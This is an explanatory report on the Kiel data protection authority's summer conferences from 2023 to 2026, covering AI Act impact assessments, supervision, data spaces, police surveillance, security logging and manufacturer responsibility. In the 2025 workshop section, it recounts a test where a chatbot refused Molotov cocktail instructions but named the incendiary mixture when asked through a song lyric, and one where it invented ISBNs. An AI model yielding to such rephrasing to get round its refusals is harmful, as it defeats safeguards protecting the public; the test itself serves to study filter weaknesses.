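Hansen compared the law to earthquake monitoring, since people cannot prevent earthquakes but can measure them and issue warnings. She asked for research, widely distributed sensors, more measurements in high-risk areas and standard procedures. In legal terms, this meant moving from a data protection impact assessment to a fundamental rights impact assessment.

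Under Article 35 GDPR, an organisation planning high-risk processing must describe it, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and plan measures against them. Where appropriate, it asks the people affected for their views. If a high risk remains, it must consult the supervisory authority before starting. Such assessments can also put pressure on manufacturers. Sjoera Nas of Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, spoke just before Hansen on how to "tame Big Tech" with the GDPR. The company's assessments for the Dutch government had led Microsoft to change how its Office software collects data about users.

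A second assessment can be useful even though Article 35 already refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, because a team that starts from the data may not consider other rights. For example, software that grades school essays can store every essay securely and still mark down pupils with dyslexia. An assessment that starts with the right to education is more likely to catch this.

As legal models, Hansen cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights, and Article 29a of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act. Article 29a would have required almost all users of high-risk systems to assess a system's reasonably foreseeable effects on fundamental rights, with particular attention to marginalised people and vulnerable groups, and to assess its harm to the environment. Users without a plan for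 reducing the risks would have been barred from using the system.

Hansen also considered it an open question how to carry out such an assessment. She illustrated this with a meme by Ali Bati, an artist known for a drawing of a horse that is half finely detailed and half scribbled, and put three question marks after the new assessment.

Article 27 of the final AI Act is much narrower. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. They must describe how and how long they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how humans will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. They must report the results to the authority that supervises AI. Article 27 omits the separate examination of environmental harm and the express duty to refrain. If a data protection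 impact assessment already covers part of the work, the new assessment only has to supplement it.

Recruitment software counts as high-risk. The city of Kiel must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment if it uses such software on job applicants, but a private shipyard in Kiel does not have to. Parliament's draft would have required an assessment from both.

The city does not have to start yet, either. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July, nine days before that deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it postpones the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 27 is tied to the earlier of these new dates, as Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus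 AI Act Delay Explained* (2026) noted before the amendment passed. For more than four years after Hansen's keynote, then, most warnings have to come from the older data protection assessment.

### Who supervises AI in Germany?

Hansen concluded by calling for cooperation among all the supervisory authorities concerned. In Oslo, she had named data protection, youth protection, copyright, competition and consumer protection as the fields for joint investigations.

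The ULD had just experienced how complicated this is within data protection alone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had no main office in the EU at the time, so every EU data protection authority was responsible for it, including those of the German states. From April 2023, the German authorities sent OpenAI a shared list of questions on topics including its legal basis, children and people's rights. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, which gave the Irish authority the lead.

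The AI Act adds another kind of supervisor, the market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market meet the Act's requirements. In September 2025 the federal digital ministry published a draft law that gave most of this work to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. The role was still unassigned for AI systems in the states at the end of 2025. The ULD expected a decision in 2026 on whether the state data protection commissioners would take on that role.

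Whatever the outcome, the data protection authorities remain responsible when AI processes personal data. A clinic in Kiel that uses an AI diagnostic system may therefore deal with one authority about the product and another about its patients' data. If the federal government centralises the supervision of businesses as planned, the federal commissioner would be the data protection authority for most companies.

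### Objections from the podium

Anne Paschke, a law professor in Braunschweig, doubted that more authorities would help. According to one thesis in *Bei Risiken und Nebenwirkungen des Datenschutzes* (Paschke, 2023), the number of authorities affects the amount of coordination and the number of official decisions more than the quality of the checks. Germany has 18 data protection authorities, and she preferred a bad compromise to "18 different perfect solutions". She also called the authorities "meta-authorities" and asked whether data protection law should settle disputes that other fields of law already have rules for.

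The ULD's own figures lend some support to her point about coordination. In 2023, when it chaired the conference of German data protection authorities, it counted nine conferences, 40 online meetings of the heads and 26 written votes, which produced five resolutions, four decisions and twelve statements. The ULD also favoured uniformity, writing that the state's data protection law had once been a model but that the aim now had to be common rules. Paschke's objection is weaker for the conflicts in Hansen's keynote, because a data protection authority cannot decide whether Apple abuses its market power, and a competition authority that ignores privacy may order a change that exposes users.

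Paschke also argued that the risks of processing data are incalculable or too high for many companies, and that this holds back innovation. The maximum GDPR fine for a large company is 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Amazon in 2022 came to $20.6 billion. She also worried about penalties without fault, but the European Court of Justice ruled them out in December 2023. The maximum is a poor guide to an ordinary company's risk in Schleswig-Holstein, where the ULD imposed no fines in 2023 and five in 2025, totalling just over €280,000.

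Her other point, about the risk of *not* processing data, is harder to answer. She named wasted resources, inefficient administration and a lack of scientific progress. The bias check is another example, since a company that is not allowed to collect data on ethnicity cannot find out which ethnic groups its system disadvantages.

Katharina Nocun, a writer and civil rights activist, took the perspective of people who receive threats. Her slides, *Herausforderungen für die Gesellschaft* (Nocun, 2023), include the line "We know where you live" and the question of whether a name and a birthday are enough to obtain an address. She argued that data protection is a kind of armour for these people. She also called the GDPR an early warning system, referring to its 72-hour deadline for data breaches. That deadline applies to reports to the authority. The people affected must be told "without undue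 delay", and only if the breach puts them at high risk.

Nocun agreed with Hansen that data protection alone is not enough. She warned that personalised social media feeds can speed up radicalisation. She thought the main problem with online hate was that victims are often left to cope alone, rather than encryption or pseudonyms.

The talk that contrasted most sharply with the keynote was "Speed up the use of AI – prevent unnecessary regulation, remove data protection obstacles!" by Dirk Schrödter, the minister in charge of the state chancellery. The ULD scheduled it after the panel on whether data protection is fit for AI, of which he was not a member. A short discussion of what needed to be done followed his talk. Only the talk's title is on record, so it is unclear which obstacles he meant or what he would have replaced them with.

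Some of these overlaps may have been in Schleswig-Holstein, which already had its own law on the use of IT by public bodies. That law set risk levels based on how independently an AI system decides and gave citizens a right to complain. Hansen said in Oslo that she expected the state would have to change it once the EU's AI Act was in force. Removing such overlaps need not weaken anyone's protection. Hansen would not have had to oppose every change to data protection law either, since she had herself named Article 9 as a difficulty for bias checks. But removing the impact assessment could weaken protection, because a public office that skips it may discover the harm only when people complain.

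## The editions of 2024 to 2026 on data sharing, security and data protection by design

The European Commission's 2020 data strategy promotes data spaces, shared infrastructures in which hospitals, companies, authorities and researchers exchange data under common rules, with separate spaces for sectors such as health and mobility. The Sommerakademie of 9 September 2024 dealt with what data spaces mean for the people whose data is exchanged.

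### 2024: archives and data spaces

The ULD devoted the first half of the morning to public archives, a much older way of keeping data for others. The ULD's programme, *Sommerakademie 2024* (2024), describes archives as data trustees that have earned particular trust. A data trustee manages data for others and should have no interest of its own in exploiting them.

Archives keep original files, which historians often cannot see for decades. Data spaces usually hold copies of data still in use, so a leak affects people in their current jobs or medical treatment.

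Data protection laws give archives wide exemptions, because deleting every file on time would destroy evidence. Someone who grew up in a children's home may want the youth welfare office to delete their file, but may need it thirty years later to prove mistreatment. Four of the five speakers on this subject came from archives or the college that trains archivists.

The second half of the morning was about data spaces. Petra Gehring of the Technical University of Darmstadt called them a "magic word" in the title of her talk, and the lawyer Tea Mustać asked whether "data altruism", the voluntary release of data for the common good, can work by design. Afternoon workshops covered the state's open data and common mistakes with access to information.

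In *Datenräume ohne Desaster*, the slides for her ten-minute slot before the panel, Hansen (2024) asked whether data spaces could avoid disaster or would have data breaches built in. She rejected putting each sector's data in one heap with a few rules, and showed two alternatives, one in which a data trustee stands between the participants and one in which the data stay where they are.

She then went through the risks and the safeguards against them, and added what can go wrong with the safeguards.

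| Risk | Safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unclear data quality | Select and describe the data carefully | No further risk listed |
| Unauthorised access | A secure processing environment with access rights, encryption, logging and audits | Data pile up in one place, and people lose control over them |
| Identification of individuals | Anonymisation, pseudonyms, running analyses without handing over the data | Recipients know more than anyone expected, and further sharing adds to what they know |

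Hansen took her example of a secure processing environment from the European Health Data Space. Researchers there work with health data inside a closed system and may take out only results that contain no personal data. The regulation that established the data space has been in force since March 2025, but most of its rules on research use apply only from March 2029.

A closed system keeps out many intruders, but it also creates what Hansen called a "single point of data", which attracts hackers, makes access easier for governments and gives power to whoever runs it.

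An invented case illustrates her warning about identification. A hospital releases treatment records without names, and at least 20 patients share each combination of age group, district and week of treatment. An employer who knows when a member of staff was in hospital can narrow the search to 20 records. Later an insurer shares data showing which of these patients arrived by ambulance, and only two did. If a colleague saw the ambulance, the employer has two records left, and if both contain the same diagnosis, the employer learns it without knowing which record is the right one. Neither release identifies anybody by itself but, as Hansen put it, the individual risks may be tolerable while the overall picture is not.

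Some techniques avoid collecting all the data in one place. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own patients' data and passes on only the changes to the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Hansen also listed a form of pseudonymisation in which the service that performs it learns neither the data nor the pseudonyms. However, changes to a model can still reveal something about individual patients, and calculating with encrypted data is slow.

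Another risk on her list was that organisations would forgo better solutions. She did not explain why, but a ministry that has already paid for a central database has little reason to replace it with something safer. This may be why she wanted technical progress first, and care before speed. She also asked for impact assessments before a data space is built, during construction and in operation.

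The day's closing panel was on Schleswig-Holstein's data strategy. A new version came out in December 2026. According to Kiel Szene's *Landesdatenstrategie Schleswig-Holstein 2026* (2026), the state government wants to issue permits faster, tell people about services before they ask, and collect data only once.

An office can tell a family about a benefit without being asked only if it knows their income, which the family may have given to another office for another purpose. The offices therefore have to share data. The 2026 conference programme included a workshop on one system for doing this, X-Road SH, a version of Estonia's data exchange system for Schleswig-Holstein. In Estonia, data stay in the original registers, and offices request single items over logged, encrypted connections. This resembles Hansen's decentralised alternative, but the law still has to specify which office may request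 which data.

### 2025: new powers for the police

A year later, on 8 September 2025, the conference was about surveillance. According to the programme, the ULD's *Sommerakademie 2025* (2025), federal and state politicians were preparing "security packages" with new powers, some of them based on facial recognition or AI. The ULD also reported on a bill from Schleswig-Holstein's government to introduce biometric facial recognition and data analysis for the police.

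Magdalena Finke, state secretary in the interior ministry, had the first and longest slot on the programme, titled "Security packages: politics delivers". Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, was to ask whether security laws need a fundamental rights check. David Werdermann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, an organisation that goes to court for civil liberties, warned of "constitutional erosion" in his title, the sharpest on the programme. Kamp and Werdermann were on the panel that followed, with Barbara Körffer for the ULD, but Finke was not. The 2023 programme had likewise scheduled Schrödter to present the government's case in a speech but not to join the discussion.

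One proposal for debate was an overall account of surveillance (*Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*), which would record all the state's surveillance measures together. The idea goes back to the Federal Constitutional Court's 2010 ruling on the retention of telecommunications data. A court that examines one law at a time may find each proportionate, even if together they leave little of a person's life unobserved. Hansen made the same kind of argument about data sharing. But it is hard to weigh a camera with facial recognition against a phone tap, and the ULD itself asked whether such an account is possible at all.

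### Security as a duty and as a risk

Hansen's own talk, *Mit Sicherheit ein Datenschutzverstoß?* (ULD, 2025), was about IT security. The title is a pun on *mit Sicherheit*, which means both "certainly" and "with security".

In 2014, as deputy commissioner, Hansen rejected the idea that security is a "super fundamental right". Hans-Peter Friedrich, then federal interior minister, had used the expression in 2013 during the debate about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Such a right would always take precedence, so nobody would have to weigh it against anything else.

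The 2025 slides are consistent with that, although Hansen started from the other side, noting that security is good for data protection and that the GDPR requires it. But she also asked whether security measures can do more harm than the threats they address, citing logging, employee monitoring, biometrics and virus scans. A security measure that processes personal data needs a legal basis like any other processing, and must be necessary and proportionate. It may also require a data protection impact assessment. Security staff mainly ask what could harm the organisation, whereas a data protection assessment has to consider all the fundamental rights of the people affected.

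Hansen's solution was to add safeguards to the security measures themselves. She called these "TOM-TOMs", after TOM, the German abbreviation for technical and organisational measures. For example, an authority that logs every access to its files to catch intruders also records when each employee works. It can replace the names in the log with pseudonyms, encrypt the log and look up a name only if there is a concrete suspicion. The authority can then still trace intruders, but supervisors cannot browse the log to see when staff work.

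The labour lawyer Peter Wedde (2025) called for a legal ban on using employee data that the employer has processed unlawfully, with exceptions only for serious crimes, not for minor offences or breaches of an employment contract. The 2024 draft of an employee data law also banned the use of such data in court proceedings over dismissals and similar measures, except in cases of obvious disproportion. The scope of the ban matters because in 2023 the Federal Labour Court allowed an employer to use footage from an open camera to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the recording did not fully comply with data protection law. If employers can win with such evidence, they have less reason to install a log with pseudonyms.

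### The workshop on the dark side of AI

In a 2025 workshop, Christian Krause of the ULD discussed the errors AI systems make and how people use these systems. The ULD's slides, *Jackpot oder Büchse der Pandora?* (2025), begin with a test in which Krause asked a chatbot for five children's books about medicine and then for their ISBNs. The second answer gave five titles with ISBNs, but only one of the titles was from the first list.

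Krause also tested guardrails, the providers' built-in limits on harmful answers. ChatGPT refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but when he asked about a pop song lyric that mentions a fuel mixture, it identified the mixture as a known incendiary. The information is hardly secret, but the test shows that whether a filter blocks an answer can depend on how somebody phrases the question.

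Krause compared the political leanings of ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, by having them rate statements on migration, vaccination, climate change and regulation from 0 to 5. The test is a useful workshop demonstration but weak evidence of a fixed political leaning, because a chatbot's ratings can change with the wording. In images from the generator Midjourney, he found fewer stereotypes than expected, but most of the people were white, although the prompt had not asked for that.

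Other slides covered deepfakes and "vibe coding", in which people let AI write software without a strict plan. Krause warned of passwords left in the code and programs that nobody understands, but also saw advantages for users who know what they are doing. He devoted several slides to psychological harm, including the case of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

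Krause ended with personal profiles. Google and Meta already know a lot about many people, and he thought they would soon feed this knowledge into their AI systems. A chatbot would then have detailed information about its users before they typed anything, which would make manipulation easier. Meta had started doing this in January 2025, when it let its assistant use information from Facebook and Instagram accounts in the United States and Canada.

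### 2026: chatbot memory and Article 25

For the conference of 14 September 2026, two weeks before the end of Hansen's term, the ULD announced another workshop by Krause, "Beyond training: how AI memories influence people". The title suggests he meant to continue from there. A chatbot with a memory keeps notes from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. These notes are separate from the model's training data, so a provider can show them to the user, delete them or leave memory off by default. Data protection by design is therefore easier to apply to memory than to training.

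The other AI workshop, "AI meets Article 25", was to bring together Walczak and Martin, who had presented the four theses in 2023, and Jens Lüssem, a professor at Kiel University of Applied Sciences.

Hansen had been working towards the year's theme since at least January 2024. *Warmlaufen für Artikel 25 DSGVO* (Hansen, 2024), a lecture from that month, opens with the same recital that the ULD later used for the invitation. For 2026 she was scheduled for a panel called "Manufacturer responsibility on the horizon: will everything be fine now?" The other members were an official of the European Data Protection Supervisor, an IT security specialist, a hospital's data protection officer and the commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, with no one listed from a large software maker.

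### A town buys an AI assistant

The problem behind the panel can arise in an ordinary purchase, such as a small town buying an AI assistant to draft replies to residents' letters. In this example, the program runs on the office computers and sends the text to the maker's servers. By default, it stores every conversation for a year and keeps details about residents. It has no function for deleting everything about one person.

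The "manufacturer gap" means that the town is responsible for a resident's letter about her debts, while the ULD cannot use Article 25 GDPR to make the software company add a deletion function. The GDPR does still apply to software makers in some cases. If the company handles the letters on its servers on the town's behalf, it is a "processor" and must secure the data and follow the town's instructions. However, a processor has no duty of its own under Article 25, and a small town can rarely negotiate changes to a standard product. A company that offers its own service to the public is fully responsible, and in November 2022 the Irish authority fined Meta €265 million for breaches of Article 25. The gap is widest when customers run the software themselves.

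The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead obliges makers of connectable products, including software, to design them securely and, as a rule, to provide security updates for at least five years. The maker's own declaration can be enough for low-risk products, while riskier ones may need an outside check. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

| Problem with the assistant | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act | With manufacturer responsibility |
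|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a flaw in the program | The town must take suitable security measures | The maker must fix the flaw | No major change |
| It stores conversations for a year | The town must shorten this or stop using the program | The maker must limit data to what the product's purpose requires | The maker would have to supply a protective default |
| The town cannot find out where data go | The town must still account for the processing | The maker must document the product and explain its security features | The maker would also have to supply the data protection details |
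| A resident wants her data deleted | The town must delete them if she has the right | No duty to provide deletion for individual residents | The maker would have to build in a suitable function |

On storage, Hansen showed in her 2025 talk that the Act contains a data minimisation rule almost identical to the GDPR's, because unnecessary data are also a security risk. But under the Act, the maker determines the product's intended purpose. If the maker describes the assistant as learning from all past letters, a year of storage may look necessary. The Act mainly covers products and the remote services they depend on, so most of these duties would not apply if the town used the assistant only through a website.

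### Should makers be responsible?

Legislators had hoped that the market would produce suitable products without an obligation, but the ULD argues in its activity report for 2025 that this has not happened. Customers often have trouble getting the information they need from manufacturers, even when they ask precise questions. They also cannot look for a certified product, because the GDPR provides for the certification of processing but not of products.

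Each customer therefore does the same research. If 1,000 municipalities each spend 20 hours finding out what the assistant stores, together they spend 20,000 hours on questions the maker could answer once. The ULD wants makers to supply standardised information for records of processing and impact assessments. It expects little extra paperwork for companies that already have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

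That estimate covers only the documentation. Rebuilding a product so that it can find and delete one person's data may cost far more. Only a large company can spread that cost over millions of customers, so the duty could strengthen the companies that municipalities already depend on. Volunteers who write free software would need an exemption, such as the one the Cyber Resilience Act has for open-source software outside commercial activity. Such an exemption matters in Schleswig-Holstein, where the state is replacing proprietary programs with open-source ones.

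The right default depends on the purpose, as with Hansen's smartphone question in 2017, and the maker of a general AI assistant does not know whether a customer will use it to handle residents' debts or to write a town festival brochure. Customers might also take a product's approval as permission for any use. The ULD gave a similar warning about the Cyber Resilience Act. It called the Act's benefits gifts that organisations still have to check, because a secure product can be used unlawfully.

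These objections support dividing the responsibility, but they are weak reasons to leave all of it with the customer. The maker can provide a deletion function, a switch for the memory and an honest list of what the program transmits without knowing what the customer will use the program for. The town can then decide whether it may use the assistant for letters about debts. At present the town has less information for that decision than the company that sold it the program, and it often lacks the settings to act on what it decides.

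Hansen also connected design with freedom in "Freiheit by Design" ("freedom by design"), a chapter she wrote with Andreas Baur and Felix Bieker for a 2025 volume on freedom in digital infrastructures from the research network Plattform Privatheit. Her foreword to the ULD's report for 2025 is about dependence on foreign providers. Authorities abroad may get access to the data those providers store, and a person or organisation on a foreign blacklist may suddenly lose a bank or email account. She argued for digital sovereignty and considered the state's open-source strategy a model for it. A duty on makers would not remove this dependence, since a product with excellent default settings can still stop working on a foreign government's orders.

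### Where the proposal stands in the EU

The German data protection authorities had for years demanded that manufacturers bear responsibility. They gained support when the federal and state governments agreed on a joint modernisation programme. In item 166, the governments committed to pushing at EU level for the GDPR to hold manufacturers and providers of standard products responsible, following the model of the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

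That was a German negotiating position. At the end of 2025, the ULD saw no room for such a debate in the Commission's current "omnibus" packages of amendments and wanted to raise it in the "digital fitness check", a broader review of EU digital law. Germany cannot rewrite Article 25 on its own, because the GDPR is EU law.

The question was still open in 2026. The GDD (2026), an association for data protection and data security, asked in its summer workshop programme whether the manufacturer gap has to stay, and the ULD's September panel described the new duty as only "on the horizon". Until the law changes, the ULD advises organisations to use their position as buyers. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have technical documentation, and a town can ask for the parts relevant to data protection when it invites bids. Manufacturers may not answer a single small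 town, but a joint tender by many municipalities would be harder to ignore.
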